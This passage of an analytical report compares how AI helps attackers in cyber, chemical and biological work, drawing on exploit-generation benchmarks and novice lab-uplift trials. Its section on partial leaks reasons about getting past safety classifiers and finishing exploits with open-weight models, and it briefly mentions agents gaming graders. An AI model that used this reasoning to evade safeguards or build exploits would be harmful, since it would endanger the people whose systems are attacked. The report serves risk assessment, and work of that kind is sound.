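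Cassidy Nelson has since argued, with former US Defense Threat Reduction Agency head Rebecca Hersman, that too much attention to lone attackers leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. In their TIME article, *Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, they also reject using pandemic viruses as a stand-in for other threats. In a passage Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they write that chemical weapons involve different technical steps and so need their own AI safety tests.

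### Where chemistry falls

Chemical weapons don't reproduce, so their developers avoid the test that Montague considers the hardest. They still have to make the substance and deliver it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, had a group of scientists study what AI might change. According to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), making highly toxic chemicals has historically required much tacit knowledge, gained from troubleshooting, improving a process and scaling it up. Access to materials and equipment has also been a barrier. AI tools can now do some of the planning and shorten it.

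Diagnosing failures therefore takes skill in chemistry, as it does in biology. Confirming the result is easier in one respect, because standard instruments can measure a substance's characteristic signature and software can compare it with a library of known ones. A chemist can often identify what is in a sample without observing its effects. This method is less reliable for unfamiliar substances and complex mixtures. The OPCW group notes that the libraries cover only a fraction of existing molecules and that some measurements have traditionally needed expert interpretation, although AI is reducing both problems. Knowing what a sample contains also doesn't explain why an attempt to make something else failed.

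Chemists can also do some of their checking on a computer. Models predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, so drug companies and safety regulators can discard unsuitable candidates before anyone makes them. The OPCW group cites a system that averaged 87% accuracy across nine kinds of toxicity test, weighting harmful and harmless chemicals equally. Repeated animal tests gave the same result 81% of the time on average. The group warns that an attacker could use similar tools to compare candidates without experiments that might leave a trace. This makes some early chemical work more like testing code, which is cheap and private. But the predictions don't establish whether the attacker can make the substance or what would happen in an attack.

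Direct comparisons of how long tests take in each field are hard to find. Chemists don't have to wait for cells to grow, so they probably get a result from a single attempt sooner than they would from many biological experiments, but far later than from running a program. Automated laboratories may shorten the testing cycle.

A biological worker risks infection, and someone testing a highly toxic chemical risks being poisoned by it, while a programmer faces no comparable physical risk. Mauroni, who is sceptical of warnings about AI and bioterrorism, doubts that an angry loner without training could handle such material safely. Wrong advice may therefore poison a chemical attacker as well as waste the attempt.

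Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. It made a chemical weapon and used it in two attacks in 1994 and 1995, which killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Its biological programme failed repeatedly. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of the cult, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Danzig explained the difference by saying that trained chemists can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The cult's lead biologist had also trained in a different branch of microbiology, so the comparison partly reflects who was on the staff.

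The cult's history suggests that slow and uninformative tests don't always put attackers off. According to Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, its repeated failures didn't dissuade it. CNAS reports that its leaders often exaggerated the progress of their projects, so even a clear failure might not have taught the organisation much. Some of its biological attacks failed because it had predicted outdoor conditions badly. Police action interrupted the weapons work several times but didn't end it before the chemical attacks. The cult was the kind of mid-sized group that Montague worries about most, and it survived several failed releases, so testing in the open doesn't always lead to quick detection, although the cult never got its biological weapons to work.

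### The three fields compared

The evidence is much better for some stages than for others. Researchers can measure how well AI writes and checks code offline, but attackers rarely publish what happens in live networks. For biological weapons, there are very few cases to study. CGSR (2026), a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, reports almost no military or terrorist use. It says experts have a clearer sense of the risk than of any existing threat. For chemistry, the evidence on identifying substances is fairly strong, but the table's comparisons of price and delay are largely inferred from how the work is done.

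In the table, "early development" means work an attacker can do before trying to cause harm, and "final use" means the conditions of a real attack. The final-use entries for biology apply to a novel agent that has to spread by itself.

| Field and stage | Price of a test | Delay | Danger to the tester | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, early development | Usually low, but high if it needs industrial equipment | Often seconds or minutes | Very low on a private computer | Often a lot, though some bugs are hard to trace |
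| Cyber, final use | Varies with the target | Often short, but the attacker may have to proceed slowly | Detection, which can end the operation | Sometimes little, because a defender may simply cut off access |
| Biology, early development | Moderate to high | Often days or weeks | Infection, accidents and discovery | Often little, especially to a novice |
| Biology, final use | Very high | Long, and repeated for each new design | Infection and detection | Little, because the organism and its surroundings are hard to separate |
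| Chemistry, early development | Moderate to high, with some cheap screening by computer | Probably shorter than in biology | Poisoning, accidents and discovery | Instruments can often identify the product, but finding the fault takes skill |
| Chemistry, final use | High | Probably short once the attack begins | Poisoning and arrest | The effect may be clear, but the substance, delivery or weather could be at fault |

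## Experiments on finding and repairing errors in attack code

Cheap tests on a private computer only help an attacker if a person or AI model can use the failed tests to produce a working exploit. Researchers have measured this ability in models by giving them a software flaw, letting them run their own code, and counting how often they succeed.

### Heelan's experiment

Heelan based his argument about industrialised hacking on an experiment with QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. One of his AI agents had found a flaw in it that had no public exploits for a model to copy. He gave the flaw to agents that used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and set them six scenarios that varied the protections switched on and the goal of the exploit. Each agent had ten runs. He capped each run at 30 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), which cost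 about $30 with Opus 4.5.

The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, and most solutions took under an hour. On the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 used 50 million tokens and took just over three hours, at a cost of about $50. Heelan had four agents working on it in parallel, so he estimates the true cost was closer to $150.

The agents produced working exploits by reading the source code, debugging and trial and error. No human had to tell them whether they were close, because Heelan's software ran each attempt and checked for the exploit's intended effect, rather than relying on the model's own assessment. Without this automatic check, an expert would have had to separate the working exploits from the plausible failures, and the expert's time would soon have limited the search. Instead, Heelan could buy more attempts by spending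 more. He found that this kept producing solutions as the tasks got harder, and that he reached the limit of his budget before the limit of the models' ability.

A check is only useful if it is hard to fool, because an agent may find a way to pass without doing the task. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) guards against this in a test of 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Its grading software makes up new random values for every attempt, so an agent can't pass by printing an answer it saw earlier. The software also runs each attempt on an untouched copy of the program and, for some stages, compares the result with a copy in which the flaw has been fixed. Lee and Brumley criticise earlier benchmarks for counting a crash as success. A crash shows that there is a flaw, but not that an attacker can control what happens next. A test that stops at the crash would therefore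 pass many attempts that are useless in an attack. Stroebl and colleagues measured the same problem of false passes in ordinary programs.

Heelan gives two caveats. QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and at most a tenth of their complexity, so success there doesn't prove that the same models could exploit a browser. The agents also relied on known gaps in the protections, as human experts usually do, and found no new ways to defeat them, although they combined the gaps into new exploits.

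Every agent in the experiment could run its code, so the results show that a search with testing works but not how much the testing contributed.

### What running the code adds

He, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RedTeam*, measured that contribution by building a group of AI agents and removing one component at a time. The agents plan an attack on a piece of software, run the next step in an isolated environment, read the result and revise the plan. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, the full system solved 59.1% of the tasks in CyBench, a set of hacking challenges. Without the ability to run anything, it solved 17.5%. Removing any other component had a much smaller effect. The rate fell to 50.0% without the system's memory of earlier tasks and to 55.2% without its security reference documents.

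The CyBench figure probably overstates the value of feedback, since an agent can't finish those challenges without running things. The paper left two other tools out of the CyBench comparison for that reason. CyberGym is a fairer test because its task, writing an input that reproduces a known flaw, is one a model can sometimes get right without feedback. Removing feedback there cut the success rate from 31.5% to 14.3%.

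Additional rounds also stop helping eventually. He and colleagues varied the number of rounds from 1 to 20 and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving after about 17. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro improved faster, peaked higher and levelled off after about 13, which suggests that a better model gains more from each failure.

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) gives the clearest figures by round. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money automatically, so a flaw in one can let a stranger empty it. Gervais and Zhou took 36 contracts that had been attacked between 2021 and 2025 and recreated the state of the blockchain just before each attack. Six models tried each contract in two separate runs, with up to five tries per run. A try succeeded if the exploit ended with more money than it started with. After a failed try, the model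 was given a record of what its code had done and why it had stopped.

| Model | Success within 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries | 4 tries | 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 13.9% | 37.5% | 45.8% | 51.4% | 54.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 23.6% | 31.9% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.9% | 15.3% | 19.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 | 4.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 9.7% | 13.9% | 16.7% |
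| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 13.9% | 15.3% |

Repeated guessing raises the cumulative success rate, so a rise doesn't by itself show that the models learned from their failures. But o3-pro succeeded in 10 of 72 runs on the first try and in 17 of the remaining 62 on the second, so its success rate per try roughly doubled, from 14% to 27%. If it had learned nothing from its failures, the rate should have dropped, because the easier contracts had already been solved. Some of the increase may come from background information that the model collected during its first try. The rate then fell to 13% on the third try and 6% on the fifth, so most of the benefit of feedback came early.

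In the published example of a run, the first two attempts failed usefully because each error message identified the obstacle, much as the one with a line number did for the photograph program. The first attempt stopped with a message that the account lacked a certain permission. The second got the permission but failed with a message that nobody would buy the tokens it had obtained. The third got the money out another way.

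### When repair fails

Three years ago, models were much worse at finding and repairing errors in code. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama on ordinary programming puzzles. A model wrote a program, ran it against a set of tests, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a new version. The researchers then asked whether the model would have done better by writing more programs from scratch instead.

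When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and tried to repair each failure once, it did about 5% better than when it wrote the same total number of programs from scratch. When it wrote two programs and tried to repair each of them ten times, it did 3% worse. Repeatedly repairing a bad program was mostly wasted effort, while starting with more programs made it more likely that one of them was nearly right.

The tests in this study were instant, free and accurate, so the cost of testing can't explain the poor results. Olausson and colleagues concluded that repairs failed because the models often couldn't identify why a program had failed. When human programmers explained the fault to GPT-4 in place of its own explanation, the share of its repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Quick, free tests are therefore not enough without someone who can interpret the results.

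Models have become much stronger since 2023, and they have better ways to investigate failures. In 2023 a model got an error message or an example of a wrong output and wrote a revision. The agents in the newer experiments can search the source code, pause a program while it runs, inspect its memory and run small tests of their own before they try again, which can give them evidence that the original failure didn't.

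None of the newer studies strictly overturns the 2023 result, though, which was that repair often did worse than fresh attempts at the same cost. A study by He and colleagues compared a system that could run code with one that couldn't, and Gervais and Zhou counted successes over successive tries. Neither compared repair with fresh attempts at equal cost. Better diagnosis is the most likely reason for the progress, but an attacker who can test cheaply may still do best by mixing repairs with new starts.

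Some failed attempts also reveal little about what went wrong, even though they may be quick to run. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied agents trying to exploit flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels, the core of each operating system. The agents did better when they could see evidence of partial progress. They failed more often when the attack depended on precise timing or on several preparations that all had to be right before anything visible happened.

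### Results from later in 2026

January's figures are out of date. Lee and Brumley's test in May used a far harder target than QuickJS, with all of V8's usual protections switched on. They divided the work into 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control, and gave each model up to 300 rounds. The eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code and often caused a crash. On one class of flaw, several gained some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that confines an attack to part of the program's memory. Of these eight, only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, on one of the 41 flaws, and it took full control on that flaw only when it ran in OpenAI's own software. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had not been publicly released, took full control on 18 of the 41.

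In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newer models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reported results on the same benchmark. The two are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, and the model took full control in 222 of 410 runs. This result isn't directly comparable to the May figure, which counts flaws rather than runs. In half of the runs, the software told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, which raised average progress only from 11.8 stages to 12.6.

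Two other tests in the same document show how much a starting point helps. In one, the model had to write working exploits from crashes that the older Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. It succeeded in 245 of 250 runs (98%), compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5. In the other, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in up-to-date open-source software by itself. It caused at least a crash in 78.7% of attempts but got full control of the program on only 17 of about 830 targets.

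The head start explains only part of the gap between 98% and 2%. The Firefox test also left out some of the browser's defences, including the barrier that isolates it from the rest of the computer, and the targets in the second test vary a good deal. Still, the recent progress has been in the later stages, since Mythos 5.1 found crashes about as often as Opus 5 did but was clearly better at building on them.

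The same document includes an assessment of Mythos 5.1 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR looked at AI research tasks rather than hacking, but found a similar pattern. The model was especially strong on tasks with a clear measure of success and plenty of objective feedback, but remained below expert level on tasks that call for more judgement.

These figures will also soon be out of date. Anthropic released the next versions in November, again with cyber safeguards on the public version and access to the other limited to vetted users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the company's smart contract simulations, the amount of money that leading models could take roughly doubled every 1.3 months over a year of releases up to Opus 4.5.

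Harder targets still take more money and sometimes more human help. A researcher at the security company Hacktron used a Claude Opus model to write a full exploit for an outdated version of Chrome inside another program. The work took a week and cost $2,283, and the researcher spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. The $2,283 is roughly 45 times the cost of Heelan's hardest task with GPT-5.2, but still little for a browser exploit. The 20 hours may matter more, because they required someone who could recognise a dead end. In a later comparison of three models, listed in Hacktron's *Security research & insights*, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra completed a Chrome exploit.

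### Repair with a weaker model

All these agents could go back to a capable model hundreds of times. A person with a partial leak may not be able to, and would then have to finish the work alone or with a model that has no effective safeguards. Such a model would probably be open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

Long sessions are hard to get past safeguards. Suppose, as an invented example, that safeguards miss 99% of harmful requests and that a single block ends the session. An attacker would then have about a 5% chance of completing 300 rounds, or 74% if the safeguards miss 99.9%. These figures overstate the protection, because real attackers can start again after a block and keep what they already have. But blocking can also push them onto a weaker model. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers it on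 most of the company's services. The classifiers fired consistently across the company's cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such work. This fallback makes a large difference, since Anthropic had earlier found that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits.

A leak of a few rounds can still be valuable. In Gervais and Zhou's experiment, o3-pro had reached about 70% of its final success rate by the second try. But each try could include several requests for information, so two tries might take more than two answers from the model.

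There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that gives a weaker model faulty attack code from a strong one and measures how often the weaker model repairs it. The nearest is the study by Jang and colleagues, which included weaker models and used 45 tasks based on publicly known flaws. In one condition, the agent received a description of the flaw and the official fix. In the other, it also received a program that demonstrates the flaw, which it had to adapt to reach a specified goal. Across 11 combinations of model and agent software, adding this program raised the success rate from 7.5% to 22.8%.

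| Model and agent software | Tasks solved without the demonstration program | Tasks solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 15 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 7 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 6 of 45 | 19 of 45 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini in Codex | 1 of 45 | 5 of 45 |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode (open-weight) | 0 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Gemma 4 31B in OpenCode (open-weight) | 0 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

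The same fragment helped the strongest models complete 16 or 17 more tasks, but the open-weight models only one or two more. It mostly helped models that could already do a good part of the work.

This is good news about partial leaks, with some qualifications. The demonstration programs were correct, so the study measured how well a model completes a good fragment, not how well it repairs a bad one. Repair should be harder, because the model also has to find the error. However, the open-weight models ran in different software from the strongest models, and the software can make a large difference. On the Linux tasks with a head start, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of 25 in one company's agent software and 10 of 25 in another's, apparently because the first made better use of the feedback. On Windows there was almost no difference. An attacker could improve the software around a weak model without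 any leak.

Each result in the table also comes from a single run per task, whereas a person with an open-weight model can run it as often as they like. Jang and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.4 test with a head start five more times. On Linux, the model solved 40.8% of the tasks in an average run and 84% at least once. On Windows, it solved 24% in an average run and 35% at least once. If the runs had been independent, it would have solved about 93% of the Linux tasks and 75% of the Windows tasks at least once. Instead, it kept solving the same few Windows tasks and failing the rest, which is consistent with the earlier discussion of repeated errors. Repeated runs can therefore make up for some of a model's weakness, but not on tasks that it can't do at all.

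Gervais and Zhou's table supports the same conclusion. Feedback multiplied the success rates of two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, by about four, the same as for o3-pro. But they started much lower, so they gained 13 or 14 percentage points while o3-pro gained 40. Both were also very cheap. A run cost about $3.59 with o3-pro and $0.03 with Qwen3, or $6.62 and $0.17 per working exploit. However, over two runs Qwen3 broke only 8 of the 36 contracts, while o3-pro broke 23. An attacker who will take any contract might prefer the cheap model, while one who wants a particular contract has more to gain from a leak by the stronger model.

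The type of fragment may also matter. Olausson and colleagues found that weaker models repaired more programs when a stronger model explained their mistakes, so a leaked explanation might be as useful as leaked code. But the stronger model explained each failure as it came up, whereas a person with one leaked answer would have no explanation for later failures.

Weak models do better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Hacktron reports that open-weight models still trail the leading ones at finding 15 real flaws in a web application, but are catching up. The essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns against treating flaw discovery and exploit development as one ability. If an attacker can already find flaws with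 an unrestricted model, a leak about finding them adds little, while a leak about turning a flaw into an exploit adds more. The attacker will need a capable model to complete the exploit.

That requirement protects people only while open-weight models lag behind. Once an open-weight model matches the January version of GPT-5.2, anyone who can run it can repeat Heelan's search without a leak. Leaks from stronger models would then matter mainly for targets too hard for the open-weight model.

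### How defenders use the same check

Defenders can run the same tests, and this has already changed the reports that software developers receive. According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, most people who used AI to look for software flaws in 2025 had a model read the code and write a report. These reports flooded the programmes that pay for such discoveries, and most described flaws that nobody could reproduce. Newer agents run the software to check each suspected flaw and discard those that aren't real. The essay predicts that developers will instead receive a flood of valid reports, which will be hard on them at first but should lead to better code.

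The Firefox test began with defensive work. Opus 4.6 found the crashes, and Firefox 148 fixed the flaws. Anthropic also sells a service that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest fixes for people to review. The company's public model will look for flaws in source code but not in finished programs whose source is hidden, because the company considers searching those programs more typical of attackers. Attackers and defenders run the same test, so the company tries to tell them apart by whether they have the source code.

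Attackers learn more from a test than defenders do, however. An attacker needs one working exploit, and a successful run proves that it works. A defender who fixes a flaw and sees the exploit fail has learned only that this exploit no longer works. Another exploit might reach the same flaw by a different route, and the fix might break something else. The defender then has to get the fix to everyone who uses the software, which no quick test can speed up.

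Gervais and Zhou estimated how likely a defender using their system was to produce a working exploit before an attacker struck. They based the estimate on 19 of the attacks, for which they could work out how long the contract had been vulnerable before the attack. With o3-pro, the chance was 46.5% if the defender started as soon as the flaw appeared, 27% after a day's delay and 21% after a week's. They also estimated that, if one contract in a thousand has a flaw of this kind, an attacker breaks even when a successful exploit is worth about $6,000, while a defender needs it to be worth about $60,000.

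## Laboratory trials with novices

An AI agent can run an exploit it has written, but a person still has to do most laboratory work. Laboratory trials of uplift therefore measure what people can do at the bench with a model's help.

Few laboratory trials with novices exist. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public one in summer 2025 at Active Site, an American research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

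### How the Active Site trial worked

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone, with firewalls blocking AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

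The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The middle three made up the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that they didn't combine into anything dangerous.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt a task as often as time allowed, but they couldn't ask another person for help or study the tasks at home. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

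### Results

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person.

| Task | Succeeded, internet only | Succeeded, with models | Median attempts to succeed, internet only | Median attempts to succeed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
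| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% limit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and the P value was below 5%. But Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of tasks they compared, so a single result above or below the limit is only weak evidence.

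The model group also succeeded sooner, by about six days on average. Half of its members had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single statistical analysis, which they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that a novice with models was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models lowering the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubling it, but not easily with a fivefold or tenfold increase.

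They then broke the last four tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of molecular cloning. That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to show up again at each later step. Still, the pattern suggests that models helped people get started and get further, even where they didn't help more people finish.

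### How much trial and error eight weeks allowed

The trial's attempt counts give some evidence about the cost of testing, although the trial wasn't designed to study it. Participants could repeat the micropipetting task several times a day. The typical successful participant needed five to eight attempts, and half of each group had passed by about day three. In the last three tasks, the typical successful participant needed only two attempts.

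More than 80% of participants never succeeded at those tasks, so they weren't easier. Each attempt took much longer, so participants had time for fewer failed attempts. They also had less time for some tasks, because virus production was open only to people who had succeeded at cell culture, and RNA quantification didn't start until session 23. By comparison, Lee and Brumley allowed a coding agent up to 300 rounds on a single software flaw.

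The high success rate in micropipetting may reflect an easier task as well as quick tests, since measuring liquids is simpler than making a virus. The trial can't separate the effect of a task's difficulty from the effect of the number of attempts people could fit in.

Molecular cloning shows that a fairly good test isn't always enough. Fewer than one in five participants succeeded, even though they could send their product to a sequencing company and learn within 24 hours exactly what they had made. That is slow compared with an error message but quick for biology. A sequencing result identifies the product but not the decision that led to it, and a person whose attempt yields nothing has no product to send.

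The model group asked for its first cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were right no more often. Hong and colleagues report that the models frequently gave wrong answers about which materials to use. In terms of the simple model of trial and error, AI made fragments quicker to obtain but no more likely to be right. A wrong start that wastes a minute or two with code could waste days in this trial.

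A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that the wrong answers did more damage than the original paper implied. The researchers and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the model group, 60 people had requested materials for the cloning task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but many had asked for several things at once, only some of them right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

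Of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials, 31 ended the trial on a plan that could never have worked. They had not found the mistake after weeks of laboratory failure, though a specialist could have found it without any lab work. This is the closest thing in the trial to direct evidence that wrong fragments go uncorrected for longer where failures are slow and hard to interpret.

The reanalysis can also be used to estimate the effect of better answers. If all 60 had worked from a correct plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task, or 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose the right materials may also have been better at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper bound. It still suggests that novices' lack of hands-on skill was only part of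 the explanation. The 41% rate is also higher than the 10% assumed in the earlier Bayes example for a novice following correct instructions, although it covers all of a person's attempts rather than one.

### Full access as a guide to partial leaks

The model group could ask anything, switch between models, upload photographs, and ask more questions after every failure, and its members sent an average of 23 prompts a day. No participant received a partial leak or had to get past a safeguard. A person with a partial leak from the same models would have had a few answers, some of them wrong, and perhaps no help when the first attempt failed.

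This makes the trial a rough upper limit on how much such a leak could have helped a novice. If eight weeks of unrestricted help raised success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, a small part of that help should usually have raised it by less. That estimate is imprecise, with a range that runs up to 2.6, and it describes an average. Full access included bad advice, so a novice whose leak happened to contain only correct answers might have done better than the average participant, but would have had no easy way of knowing that the answers were correct.

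Among people with access to models, those who used them more didn't do significantly better at cell culture, and neither did those who uploaded more photographs. If extra help added little, losing some of it might also matter little, and a partial leak could help nearly as much as full access. But people chose how much to use the models, and those who struggled may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

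Participants' opinions suggest that written answers are of limited help in a laboratory. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work conveys manual technique and the look of healthy cells better than text does.

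### What a trial of this size could miss

The absence of a difference in the core sequence is weak evidence that models had no effect on it. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the sequence. Far fewer did, which left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). The trial would therefore probably have missed a doubling of novices' success. Active Site similarly observes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

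The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, but could take longer than eight weeks, work in the evenings, and recruit someone who knew more.

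The trial also covers only models from mid-2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so those two had little time to affect the results. Developers have since released several stronger generations.

More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without AI or a teacher. The task requires sterile technique and judgement of cell health, which biologists often say people learn from a mentor. For this task, at least, determined beginners could acquire enough tacit knowledge from videos, reading and repeated attempts.

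### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence.

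Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. People who do this work every day may underestimate how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 virologists, so the difference could be due to chance.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and nearly half didn't change their estimate. The forecasters put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded. A fivefold difference in laboratory success would roughly double their initial estimate, presumably because laboratory skill is one obstacle among several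 and many outbreaks wouldn't involve novices.

They expected little from newer models. Their median forecast for the model group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those figures look low if wrong advice held people back as much as the reanalysis suggests, because better models can give more accurate advice.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller trial, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure that makes bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Each person had up to two attempts.

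On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. After the second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had completed all three days. If the first gap wasn't due to chance, the model mostly saved people an attempt, much as models reduced the number of attempts at cell culture in the Active Site trial.

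A final laboratory test looked for the protein and found it in samples from three people with the model and two without. One person in each group had passed every daily check but made no protein. The daily checks mainly showed whether the bacteria were growing, which they can do without making the protein. These were false passes like those Stroebl and colleagues found in code, and both people had finished all three days before the final test revealed the failure.

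The model also made mistakes unrelated to biology. In early runs, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, but people then complained that its long answers slowed them down. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are probably higher than people working alone would have achieved.

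The researchers suggest that later trials include obstacles, such as mislabelled samples, that people without AI might struggle to diagnose. Such trials would measure whether a model helps people find faults, separately from whether it helps them follow a procedure, which neither existing trial does.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found in the transcripts and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect a new trial to show more uplift.

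*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design cloning experiments from start to finish. In results from October 2026, the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. Its failures were mostly near misses. It rarely lacked basic knowledge, but its plans contained errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely check for.

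Both findings can be true, because choosing the right materials from a list takes one decision, while a full plan takes many, all of which have to be right. Given ten attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra produced at least one correct protocol for 36 of the 50 tasks. The benchmark's graders could identify the correct protocols, but a novice would have to recognise them or try the candidates in the lab, where ten attempts could take months.

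No published laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relies on the Active Site trial for its main laboratory evidence. It contrasts that trial's result with a 2026 study of computer-only biology tasks, in which novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI developer Reflection published in November 2026, describes a trial in which 20 people wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Reflection says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models.

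### Slow tests for the researchers too

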